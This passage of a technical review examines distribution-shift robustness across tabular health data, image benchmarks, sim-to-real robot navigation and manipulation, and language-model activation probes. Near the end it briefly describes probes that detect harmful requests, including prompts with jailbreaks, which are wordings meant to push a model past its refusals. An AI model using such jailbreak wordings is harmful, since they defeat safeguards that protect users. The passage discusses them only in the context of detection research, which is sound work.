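The left side is the amount of information the prediction contains about the true answer. On the right, I(φ; Y | E) is the amount the features contain about the answer within one environment. I(Y; E | φ) measures conditional shift, which is how much information the environment adds about the answer once the features are known. The last term is the information about the answer that is in the features but missing from the prediction. Adding a column that tracks a hidden confounder can increase I(φ; Y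 | E) and reduce the conditional shift. In the example, once we know the size of someone's home, knowing their town adds less information about their health.

The formula is an exact identity. Reddy and colleagues also argue that both brackets are zero when there is a hidden confounder and the features are either all causes or all effects of the answer. The best strategy would then be to learn the relation that holds within each environment instead of one invariant relation. But a hidden confounder doesn't guarantee that the brackets are zero. Suppose U identifies the hospital, X is a coin flip almost unrelated to U, and Y is 1 when the two match. The hospital alone then gives almost no information about Y, but the hospital and X together determine Y completely. Each bracket is therefore close to −1 bit.

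Their estimates of conditional shift in eight real tables also look unreliable. The total shift in a table equals both I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) and I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X). For hospital readmission, however, the published estimates give 0.18 for the first sum and 2.13 for the second. The second sum includes an estimated conditional shift, I(Y; E | X), of 2.03, even though a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information.

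The accuracy results don't depend on those estimates. This table shows average out-of-distribution accuracy, in percent, for the column groups that Nastl and Hardt defined:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises error in the worst training environment) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
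| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalises differences in error between environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal columns raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Adding all the remaining columns changed it by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, and three of the five methods got slightly worse. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random choices of settings, while Nastl and Hardt tuned each method. This may explain why Reddy and colleagues' results favour the full set less consistently. In both studies, using only the few columns that are certain to be causes clearly lowered accuracy, but the evidence for adding clearly non-causal columns is weaker.

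*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024), a theoretical paper on health data, likewise warns against leaving out information about the patient. It considers a model that predicts a disease from a biomarker that the disease affects. Other variables can link the disease and the biomarker in ways that change between places, and the paper shows that ignoring those variables does not in general make the model robust.

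### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

Methods designed to learn invariant features have also shown no clear advantage on images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets and found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best results from the specialised methods.

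One possible reason is that the tests rarely lower a model's score for using spurious correlations. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Some researchers take it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice.

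Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, dispute this. They argue that a benchmark can reliably test for causal features if the non-causal links reverse in the new setting, or become weak enough relative to noise. Models that exploit those links would then gain accuracy in-distribution and lose it out of distribution, so the two accuracies should not show a strong positive correlation across models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found that most of the leading benchmarks show this correlation, and concluded that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids spurious correlations.

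Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, but it will still look accurate if the test hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment.

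These benchmarks can still be useful. If spurious links usually persist from one hospital to the next, a benchmark in which they persist gives a fair estimate of accuracy at a typical new hospital, but it can't show what happens when a link breaks. Ignoring chest tubes wouldn't raise a concept bottleneck's score on such a benchmark, and the bottleneck might score lower than a model that uses them. The benchmarks in this dispute contain images and text, so their lack of reversals doesn't directly explain the results from Nastl and Hardt's tables, though a similar lack of reversals there could have helped the models that used every column.

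An average over a whole test set can also hide cases where the link does not hold. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases with a method called OODSelect. They trained several hundred to several thousand models on each dataset and recorded which test images or texts each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. To guard against chance patterns, they tested each subset on models they had not used to select it.

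The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

| Dataset | Shift | Share of out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 77% |
| Online comments | Different demographic groups mentioned | 47% |
| Tumour slides | New hospitals (two tested separately) | 27% and 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | New photo collection | 30% |
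| Wild animals | New camera location | 25% |
| Objects in several art styles (PACS) | Sketches | 6% |

The correlation was +0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the 55,000-image subset is not just a collection of hard or mislabelled cases.

But a correlation shows the direction of an effect, not its size. The X-ray subset makes up 77% of the test set, so if accuracy on it fell by one point, accuracy on the other 23% would have to rise by more than 3.3 points for the overall figure to improve. Better models did improve overall, so they probably lost much less accuracy on the subset than they gained elsewhere. It is also unclear what the images in the subset have in common. One category of lung-lining problem was recorded for 68% of them,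 only modestly more than the 61% in the full set. The wildlife subset is easier to interpret. It tends to contain partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the excluded images, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, look more like the training photographs.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ordinary training with seven methods designed to generalize to new domains, under both real and planted shifts. For the real shift, they trained models to detect pneumonia on two American X-ray collections and tested them on one from outside the United States. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.718, and the seven methods ranged from 0.600 to 0.756. A model trained on the foreign collection itself reached 0.841. When the models detected eight conditions at once, none of the seven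 methods beat ordinary training.

The researchers then used intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. They added a column that gave the true outcome for some patients and the wrong one for others. It was wrong for 90% of patients in the test region, so a model that relied on it would do badly there. The table gives AUC in the test region.

| Patients with a wrong value in training, average over regions | Ordinary training | Best special method |
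|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Without the added column, ordinary training scored 0.879. The special methods helped most when the column had been very reliable in training, but even then the best of them did worse than guessing. Choosing the version of the ordinary model that did best on a separate region, where the column was wrong for half the patients, raised its AUC in the first row from 0.305 to 0.678. This helped far more than any of the special methods, and it took only a small amount of data from somewhere closer to the new setting.

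In another of their experiments, an extra named column did harm. They removed patients from the records so that men died far more often than women in the training regions, but women died more often in the test region. An ordinary model had an AUC of 0.766 without the patient's sex and 0.652 with it. Nastl and Hardt's finding that more columns are better therefore depends on links between columns and outcomes not reversing this sharply. For X-rays, the researchers planted a link between sex and pneumonia in the training collections that disappeared, rather than reversed, in the test collection. Giving the model the patient's sex then made no clear difference.

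### Hand-designed features from wearable sensors

Few of these studies compare human-designed features with learned ones. A more direct comparison is possible in activity recognition, which uses sensors in a phone or wristband to tell whether someone is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. An engineer can compute features such as the average acceleration or the strongest frequency in the movement and give them to a simple classifier, or a deep network can learn its own features from the raw signal.

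In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization in Human Activity Recognition*, Bento and colleagues (2022) tested both approaches on several public datasets that they had converted to a common format. The deep networks did better on data close to the training data, but the hand-designed features overtook them as the test data moved further from the training conditions.

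This is better evidence for human-designed features than the 16 tables provide, because it compares them with learned features. A fixed formula computes the strongest frequency, so the number means the same thing on any device, even if a loose strap changes its relation to walking. But a bottleneck model has to learn to detect a concept such as a bone spur, and that detector can fail on a new scanner. The result therefore supports named variables most strongly where people can calculate them directly from the input. It doesn't separate the effect of naming the variables from the effect of using a simpler model with fewer parameters.

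### Answering questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture, such as "What colour is the cup to the left of the plate?" An end-to-end system maps the picture and question directly to an answer. A neuro-symbolic system turns the question into a short program, which might find the plate, find the cup to its left and report the cup's colour. Neural networks still do the recognition, but each step has a stated purpose and produces a result that a person can check.

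*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compared end-to-end and neuro-symbolic systems on several kinds of shift. Some tests combined familiar elements in new ways, and others made small changes to a question or picture that changed the right answer. The end-to-end systems lost substantial accuracy on all the tests. The neuro-symbolic systems lost less on most of them, but lost more than the end-to-end systems when moved from the GQA benchmark to VQA.

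A likely reason is that the two benchmarks' questions were written in different ways. GQA's were generated automatically from structured scene descriptions, which makes them easy to translate into a fixed set of program steps. People wrote VQA's questions, and some may need a step that the system doesn't have. An explicit program helps when a new question needs familiar steps in a new order, but it can fail completely if a needed step is missing. Concept bottlenecks showed the same weakness on the robots with unfamiliar foot shapes.

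The neuro-symbolic systems also improved quickly when the researchers gave them a few training examples from the new setting. The initial drop in performance may therefore matter less to a developer who can collect and label some new data than to one who has to use the system unchanged.

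## Robots and vehicles trained in simulation and tested in the real world

The visual question answering systems improved quickly with a few examples from the new setting, but robots are harder to improve this way. A robot that learns to find a sofa in an unfamiliar house by mapping camera images directly to movements typically needs tens of thousands of demonstrations or hundreds of millions of practice steps. Collecting that much experience on a physical robot is unrealistic, according to *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022). Developers therefore often train the robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, in a simulator, so they know in advance that moving it to the real world will cause a distribution shift.

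### The gap between simulated and real images

A simulated living room has slightly wrong textures, shadows and reflections. This visual difference is mostly covariate shift, because the sofa looks different but the correct path around it stays the same. The physics also differs, since a simulated robot commanded to move 25 cm can move exactly that far, while a real one slips a little.

One response is to keep a policy that works from pixels but change the images it is trained on. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In domain randomization, developers randomly vary the background, lighting, camera position and so on, hoping that a real kitchen will look like one more variation. The alternative is to make the simulated images more realistic. *RoboRender* (2026), for example, uses a generative video model to turn simulated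 recordings into photorealistic video.

Another response is to give the policy the output of a perception system instead of the camera image. This output can be a map of the room or a segmentation, which gives each pixel a label such as "couch" or "road". A map of a simulated room can look just like a map of a real one, even if the images look quite different.

This design is a bottleneck model in which the perception system is the concept encoder and the policy is the label predictor. It lets developers train the perception system on real photographs, which people have already labelled in large numbers, and train the policy in simulation.

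### Three ways to search six homes

Gervet and colleagues compared these approaches on a wheeled robot. In each attempt, it had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in a home that was new to it. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object, having taken at most 200 steps and had at most 20 collisions. Three systems each made 60 attempts across six homes.

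The modular system labels the objects in the camera image, locates them with a depth camera, and marks them on an overhead map of the home divided into 5 cm squares. The map also shows obstacles, explored areas and where the robot has been. Every 25 steps, a network trained in simulated homes uses the map to pick a place to explore, based on where the target is likely to be. A conventional planning program then computes the route.

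The classical system has the same map and planner but always heads for the nearest unexplored area, whatever it is looking for. Its exploration rule is not trained.

The end-to-end system is a single policy network that takes in the colour image, depth image, segmentation and robot's position, and outputs the next movement. It has no explicit map, so it must keep track of the home in its internal activations. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator. When Gervet and colleagues chose this design, it had the best results on a leading simulation benchmark.

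| System | Success in simulation | Success in six real homes | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% | +9 points |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | +2 points |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | not tested in all six | – |
| End-to-end, version used in the homes | 48% | 23% | −25 points |

The version of the end-to-end system that was tested in all six homes scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes, a drop of 25 points. The paper's summary reports a drop of 54 points, from 77% to 23%, but the 77% comes from a different version that was not tested in all six homes.

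A 25-point fall over 60 attempts is far larger than chance would normally produce, but the modular system's 9-point rise could be luck.

The step limits also differed, at 500 in the simulation benchmark and 200 in the homes. This difference explains little of the fall in the end-to-end system's success rate, because the robot ran out of steps without also exceeding the collision limit in only 8 of its 46 failures. Even if a longer limit had turned all eight into successes, the success rate would have been 37%, still below 48%.

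The map-based systems failed for different reasons. Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor. Noisy readings could fill in a doorway on the map, making the room behind it unreachable, and reflections in television screens also caused errors. Wrong object labels caused none of the modular system's failures but 3 of the classical system's 12. When a doorway is filled in, the planner is working correctly but the interpretable variable, the map, is wrong. An engineer can see the mistake by comparing the map with the room.

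### The best version in simulation was the worst in reality

Gervet and colleagues tested four end-to-end versions in one home before choosing one for the six homes. They scanned that home to make a simulated copy, so each version could make the same ten attempts in the real home and the copy. The versions differed in their camera settings, in the images used to train the segmentation network, and in whether the policy, after learning from demonstrations, was trained further with reinforcement learning, in which it practises and is rewarded for success.

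| Camera settings | Segmentation network trained on | Policy learned from | Simulation benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's | Simulated images | Demonstrations and reinforcement | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| Robot's | Simulated images | Demonstrations and reinforcement | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| Robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations and reinforcement | 61% | 60% | 10% |
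| Robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations only | 48% | 50% | 30% |

The ranking in simulation is almost the reverse of the ranking in the real home. The version that did best in simulation succeeded in eight of ten attempts in the simulated copy of the home, but in none of the same ten attempts in the real one. The modular and classical systems both succeeded in 90% of attempts in the real home.

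Each version had only ten attempts, so 0%, 10% and 30% differ by at most three successes, and the real-world ranking is uncertain. But the success rates of the first two versions fell too far for luck to explain. In most of the benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined, the rankings do not reverse like this. Here, several choices that raised the simulation score probably made the policy rely more on details that only the simulator has.

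### Why having a segmentation was not enough

The end-to-end version tested in the six homes used the same segmentation network as the modular system, so it had the same "couch" and "toilet" labels. But it also received the raw colour and depth images, and nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on how they looked in the simulator. These images could affect the output even when the labels were right, like information that leaks around a concept bottleneck. In Yang and colleagues' X-ray tests, the concept model that kept unnamed features alongside its named ones also gained nothing from the named ones.

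A named variable is no more robust than other learned features if its encoder was trained only on simulated images. Gervet and colleagues tested segmentation networks using a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. A network trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, while one trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. The modular system worked in real homes partly because its "couch" detector was trained on photographs of real couches.

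Developers can replace the segmentation network and leave the rest of the modular system alone, because the later parts receive only the map. In the end-to-end system, the policy adapts to the errors of one particular segmentation network during training, so replacing that network requires training a new policy. Gervet and colleagues also had to retrain the end-to-end policy for the robot's camera, which had a 42-degree field of view, compared with 79 degrees for the benchmark's camera.

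However, the study has only one system of each type, and they differ in much more than their inputs. The modular system has a map that serves as a memory and a planner with obstacle avoidance built in. The end-to-end network had to learn both skills from demonstrations. It often came near the target without stopping, and it kept returning to places it had already searched. A better memory might have fixed some of these failures, even with raw pixels as input.

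Small error rates also add up when a network chooses every movement. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps, any serious mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If mistakes occur on 0.2% of steps, 82% of attempts succeed. If the unfamiliar images raise that rate to 1%, only 37% succeed. The modular system's network makes only about four decisions in the same attempt, and the planner handles the rest.

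The most useful missing comparison is an end-to-end policy that receives the segmentation but no raw images, which Gervet and colleagues say they did not test. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 67-point difference between the modular and end-to-end systems in real homes comes from removing pixels and how much comes from adding a map and a planner. Most of the lead doesn't depend on a learned exploration rule, since the classical system reached 80% without one.

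### A road mask for a small truck

An earlier driving study, *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018), came closer to a controlled comparison. Its driving system used human-readable variables for both the policy's input and its output.

A perception network marks each pixel as "road" or "not road" before the image reaches the policy. This removes texture, lighting and weather but keeps the shape of the road and of anything blocking it. The policy then outputs the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead, and a standard controller sets the steering and throttle to drive towards them, so the policy doesn't have to account for differences between the simulated and real vehicles.

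The policy learned from 28 hours of simulated driving by an automated expert, and the perception network learned from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of real streets. Müller and colleagues trained the policy on the network's imperfect road masks rather than perfect ones from the simulator, so that it could adapt to the kinds of errors it would encounter on real roads. This avoids the mismatch that affects label predictors trained on true concept values.

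The researchers trained policies with each combination of input (camera image or road mask) and output (vehicle controls or waypoints) to separate the effects of the two interfaces. They first tested the policies in simulation, in the training town and a second town, with familiar and unfamiliar weather.

- The policy from images to controls was about a quarter as successful in the second town as in the training town. In the new weather, it didn't complete a single trip.
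- Changing the output to waypoints roughly doubled success in the second town, but the policy still completed no trips in the new weather.
- Changing the input to the road mask while keeping direct controls allowed some trips in the new weather, though the policy drove poorly overall.
- Using both the mask and the waypoints gave the best results in the new weather. They were better than those of an image-based policy trained with domain randomization over 12 kinds of weather.

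The input interface thus helped with changes in appearance, and the output interface helped with a new road layout. Neither was enough alone.

The researchers then moved the policies to a truck one-fifth of normal size, without further training. It had to follow a road to its end from 11 starting points, over distances of 10 to 50 metres. The best image-based policy succeeded in 27% of trials. The policy with both interfaces succeeded in 82%, and 100% when its training included extra random changes to the images. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 km, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns on the first attempt and needed help once, after it got stuck on a kerb.

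There were few trials, but 3 successes out of 11 against 9 or 11 is a large difference. A more serious problem is that the systems with road masks benefited from thousands of real street photographs that weren't used to train the image-based policies. When Müller and colleagues trained the perception network on simulated images instead, the overlap between its road masks and the true road fell from 97.5% in simulation to 56.7% on real streets. The network trained on Cityscapes reached 87.4% on the same streets, so part of the truck's success came from the real photographs.

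The experiment lacked one control, an image-based policy whose network had first learned to find roads in Cityscapes. Such a policy might have kept most of the benefit without a named bottleneck, as a network tuned on concept labels did in the X-ray experiments. The interface did make the photographs easy to use, because people can label roads in a photograph much more easily than the right steering angle.

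The mask also leaves out lane markings, traffic lights and signs, and it doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car. The training simulations had no other traffic. A car on a public road would need many more named variables, and each would need an encoder that works in new places.

### Policies that transfer from pixels

The image-based policies in these two studies were trained with little visual variety by today's standards. Müller and colleagues could vary the weather in their simulator but couldn't randomize textures. In 2022, Gervet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether developers could randomize the appearance of entire houses well enough.

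*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy, MolmoBot, trained on much more varied simulations. Its training set has 1.7 million simulated demonstrations from about 94,000 indoor environments, with random lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. The policy takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs the arm's next movements with no map, segmentation or other named step in between. Its image encoder was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, and the researchers froze it so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator's flaws.

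MolmoBot and two π models each made 120 attempts at real-world pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, in four rooms at two institutions. MolmoBot had never trained on data from a real robot, while the two π models had trained on more than 10,000 hours of it.

| Policy | Robot training data | Success in real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% |
| Same design as π0 | Simulated | 46.5% |
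| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% |
| π0 | Real | 9% |

The second and fourth rows show how much success rates can differ when the training data changes but the design stays the same. Neither model has a named interface, yet their success rates differ by about 37 points. The simulated data may have suited the test better, since it consisted almost entirely of picking up and placing objects. MolmoBot's lead also varied by room. In the kitchen, MolmoBot succeeded in 70% of attempts and π0.5 in 63%. In the bedroom, where the objects lay on a bed instead of a table, MolmoBot succeeded in 87% and π0.5 in 10%.

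MolmoBot, which works directly from raw pixels, picked up objects about as reliably when tested with a photorealistic renderer that hadn't produced its training images. Its success rate was 64.0%, compared with 66.8% with the original renderer, a difference within the margin of error. This test isolates the effect of appearance better than the tests in real rooms, where the objects and physics changed too.

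The reason is less clear. In real-world tests, adding demonstrations improved the policy, but adding environments had little effect, and the benefit of adding more kinds of object levelled off quickly. The researchers suggest that the pretrained encoder may already supply much of the visual robustness. If so, random scenery in the simulator matters less than the encoder's earlier training on varied images.

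*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors from camera images and found that visual randomization mattered a great deal. A policy trained without it succeeded only 5% to 20% of the time when tested on unfamiliar appearances. Removing just the random lighting lowered success by 15% to 30%, and the drop was largest for pulling open doors with lever handles. Randomizing with plain colours, as earlier projects had done, also worked less well than randomizing with a wide range of realistic materials.

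A version of MolmoBot that specialised in doors opened 78% of them in simulation but only two of nine in the real world, even though it also received a point marking where the door was. Hardware faults affected five of the nine attempts. The robot also had difficulty grasping handles on the right-hand side, which were rare in its training data, and a point marking the door's location can't make up for a grasp that the policy never learned.

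These results show that the end-to-end policy's failure in the six homes isn't typical of all pixel-based policies. Training with enough variety can provide much of the robustness that a segmentation provides. The results don't show that pixels are better than named variables, because neither study includes a policy that plans from a map or segmentation. Navigating a whole house may also still be harder, since MolmoBot's best results come from short tasks within reach of a fixed arm.

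### Paths, masks and depth estimates

Recent robots can also get named variables from a vision-language model, which recognizes many more objects than a segmentation network with a fixed list. Developers train the model to output simple guidance, which a smaller policy turns into movements.

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a drawn path as the intermediate variable. A vision-language model takes a camera image and an instruction and predicts where the robot's gripper should move across the image and where it should open and close. The system draws this path on the image, and a smaller policy with access to depth information follows it. The vision-language model's training data came partly from simulated robots and included nothing from the test setting. The smaller policy learned from 320 demonstrations on the real robot, so only the vision-language model had to transfer from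 simulation to the real world.

In 222 real-world trials with changes in objects, lighting, clutter and wording, HAMSTER scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than OpenVLA, which maps images and instructions directly to movements. The scores include partial credit, such as for reaching an object without picking it up. To check whether the simulated data alone explained the difference, Li and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on the data from the simulated robots. Its score on basic pick-and-place tasks was 0.54 with the extra data and 0.58 without it. OpenVLA evidently couldn't use simulated movements as well as HAMSTER could use simulated paths.

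In a smaller test of ten trials per system, the researchers moved the camera. The table gives the average score with partial credit, followed by the share of trials the robot fully completed.

| System | Original camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.60 (30%) | 0.23 (0%) |
| HAMSTER, path drawn on the image | 0.83 (70%) | 0.73 (40%) |
| HAMSTER, path in a separate image | 1.00 (100%) | 0.98 (90%) |

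HAMSTER was more accurate in both positions and lost less of its score. The results also depended on how the smaller policy received the path. Li and colleagues suggest that one step in that policy's processing breaks up a path drawn on the image, while a path supplied as a separate image stays intact.

A larger set of tests in simulation, however, does not show that HAMSTER's paths make the smaller policy less sensitive to change. With no change to the scene, the policy succeeded 43% of the time without paths and 57% with them. Averaged over 14 changes, such as a new table texture or camera position, it succeeded 35% of the time without paths and 46% with them. The changes therefore lowered the success rate by 8 points without paths and 11 points with them. HAMSTER's advantage in these tests comes from being better at the task in general.

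A path drawn on the camera image leaves the other pixels visible, as the segmentation did for the end-to-end policy in the six homes. In *PEEK*, Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025) removed most of those pixels. Their vision-language model predicts a path and a set of points that matter for the task, and the system blacks out everything except small squares around those points. They trained the policy on 2,500 simulated demonstrations of cube stacking and tested it on a real arm, first with only the cubes on the table and then with clutter around them. Each figure is the published average, over 20 trials, of how much of the task the robot completed.

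| Guidance given to the same type of policy | Cubes only | With clutter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| Path only (HAMSTER) | 82% | 0% |
| Mask only, from an object detector | 45% | 20% |
| Path and mask (PEEK) | 83% | 77% |

With only the cubes present, adding the mask to the path barely improved performance. In clutter, the policy given only the path failed completely, while the policy given both did nearly as well as it had without clutter. This supports the idea that a named variable protects a policy against changes in appearance mainly when the policy can't see the pixels that changed.

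The mask has to be right, too. The object detector often left irrelevant objects in view, and masks based on it helped much less. The table is also not a perfect comparison of paths and masks, because each row uses a different model to produce the guidance. In a controlled comparison in simulation, with no guidance the policy succeeded 33.5% of the time. Success was 52.8% with a path, 65.6% with a mask and 73.6% with both. (The paper's headline figure, a 41-fold improvement in the real world, comes from dividing by a baseline close to zero.)

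Depth estimates can also guide a robot. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a model that predicts the distance to the surfaces in a scene and sketches a path before the robot moves. A user can redraw the path to change what the robot does, which is a form of concept intervention. The successor model, *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), divides the image into a 10-by-10 grid and predicts one of 128 depth codes for each square. To save time, it updates the codes only for squares where the image has changed. The researchers report that the depth step further improves the robot's performance.

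The depth grid is easy to read, but even a correct grid doesn't show that the robot is acting on it, because the part of the model that produces movements also receives information from the camera images. During fine-tuning, a learned gate controls how much that part uses the depth codes, and the gate starts at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The codes also come from training on another network's depth estimates rather than on measured distances, so the grid may reproduce that network's errors. A developer could test whether the robot uses the grid by changing the depth codes while keeping the camera image the same and checking whether the movements change.

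### What a driving fleet's record can show

Taking self-driving cars to a new city is a much larger version of the truck experiment. Suppose one company's cars plan from a map of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, while a rival's cars use a network that goes from camera images to steering. If the first company reports fewer collisions per kilometre in the new city, the map is only one possible reason. The company may also have more sensors, more training data from similar streets, or staff who take over in difficult situations, or it may have started in an easier district or waited for better weather.

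Comparing a company's current driving record with its earlier one doesn't isolate the effect of the interface either. By the time a company replaces a modular system with an end-to-end one, it has usually collected more data and may have changed the cars too. The two designs also aren't always distinct, because a network that steers from images can also display the vehicles and lanes it detects, though the display may not affect the steering.

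A fair test would use the same cars, sensors, training data and routes, and change only what the policy receives and what it outputs. Müller and colleagues came close to this with their four combinations, but they used a small truck with no other traffic. For a full-size fleet, a company could run both policies on the same recorded drives from the new city. Recordings don't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre, so the company would also need supervised trials on the road.

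## Named features and unnamed directions inside trained networks

A comparison inside a single trained network can hold almost everything else constant, unlike a comparison of two driving fleets. Researchers run a text through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and try to detect some property of the text from those activations. A dense probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe uses a few sparse autoencoder features that people can try to name.

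### How the two kinds of probe work

Let x be the list of activations, often a few thousand numbers. A dense probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes

P(property present) = σ(w·x + c),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled texts sets the weights w and the constant c. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the probe works whether or not anyone knows what else that direction responds to.

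A sparse autoencoder approximates the same activations as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any one text. The full set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. If x̂ is the approximation, the basic version of the method minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where the second term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. This training needs no labels. The names come afterwards, as short descriptions written by a person or a language model, such as "mentions of living rooms".

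In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built sparse probes from the k features whose average strength differed most between training texts with and without the property. They chose these features without using their descriptions, then fitted a logistic regression to the k feature strengths.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 why they had expected sparse probes to generalize better. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up many weak correlations that hold only in the training data. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful features should capture only the most important correlations. This resembles the argument for using a short list of concepts in a bottleneck model. Their reasoning assumes that the autoencoder has found features for the property being probed, and that those features still respond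 to it in new conditions.

### Eight shifted test sets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and tested probes on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Under ordinary conditions, sparse probes beat the dense baseline on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no overall advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

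For distribution shift, the researchers used Gemma alone and tested eight tasks on 300 shifted examples each:

- Three tasks ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room". The researchers changed the language of the test texts.
- Three tasks ask about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician. The researchers altered how the names were written or substituted cartoon characters.
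- Two tasks, on grammar and logical entailment, had existing test sets designed as more extreme versions.

Plain logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the sparse probes on these tests.

The sparse probes may have done badly because they relied on spurious features. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues built an eight-feature probe for each of three tasks on which sparse probes had performed poorly. One language model described the features. The researchers told another, o1, what kind of shift to expect and had it rank the features by relevance to the task. They then removed the lowest-ranked features step by step.

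Cutting the probe from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and 0.052 for the entailment task. On the politician task, this pruning evidently lowered the AUC by 0.077. The researchers call the change an increase in the paper's main text, but they report in the appendix that pruning failed on this task and conclude that the task needs all eight features.

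Even where pruning helped, the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The table shows why, giving the AUC of six of the eight features for "living room", each used alone, on English texts and French translations.

| Description of the feature, shortened | o1's relevance rank | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
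| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house, such as the kitchen | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The living-room feature is not spurious, and it ranked English texts almost perfectly. But when the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. "Mentions of living rooms in English" would be a more accurate name. The description came from texts that activated the feature, so nobody would notice from those texts alone that it does not respond to French.

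Kantamneni and colleagues found that o1's ranking of the features, based on their descriptions, roughly matched their AUC on the shifted texts. However, the feature for laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last, had the highest AUC in French. The researchers suspect that either its description is inaccurate or the French test set has its own spurious regularity.

### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

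Smith and colleagues tested a less literal property, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained their probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. It also included harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as listing synonyms for the text's key words.

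The dense probe was nearly perfect on both kinds of test. No single feature fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the shifted prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

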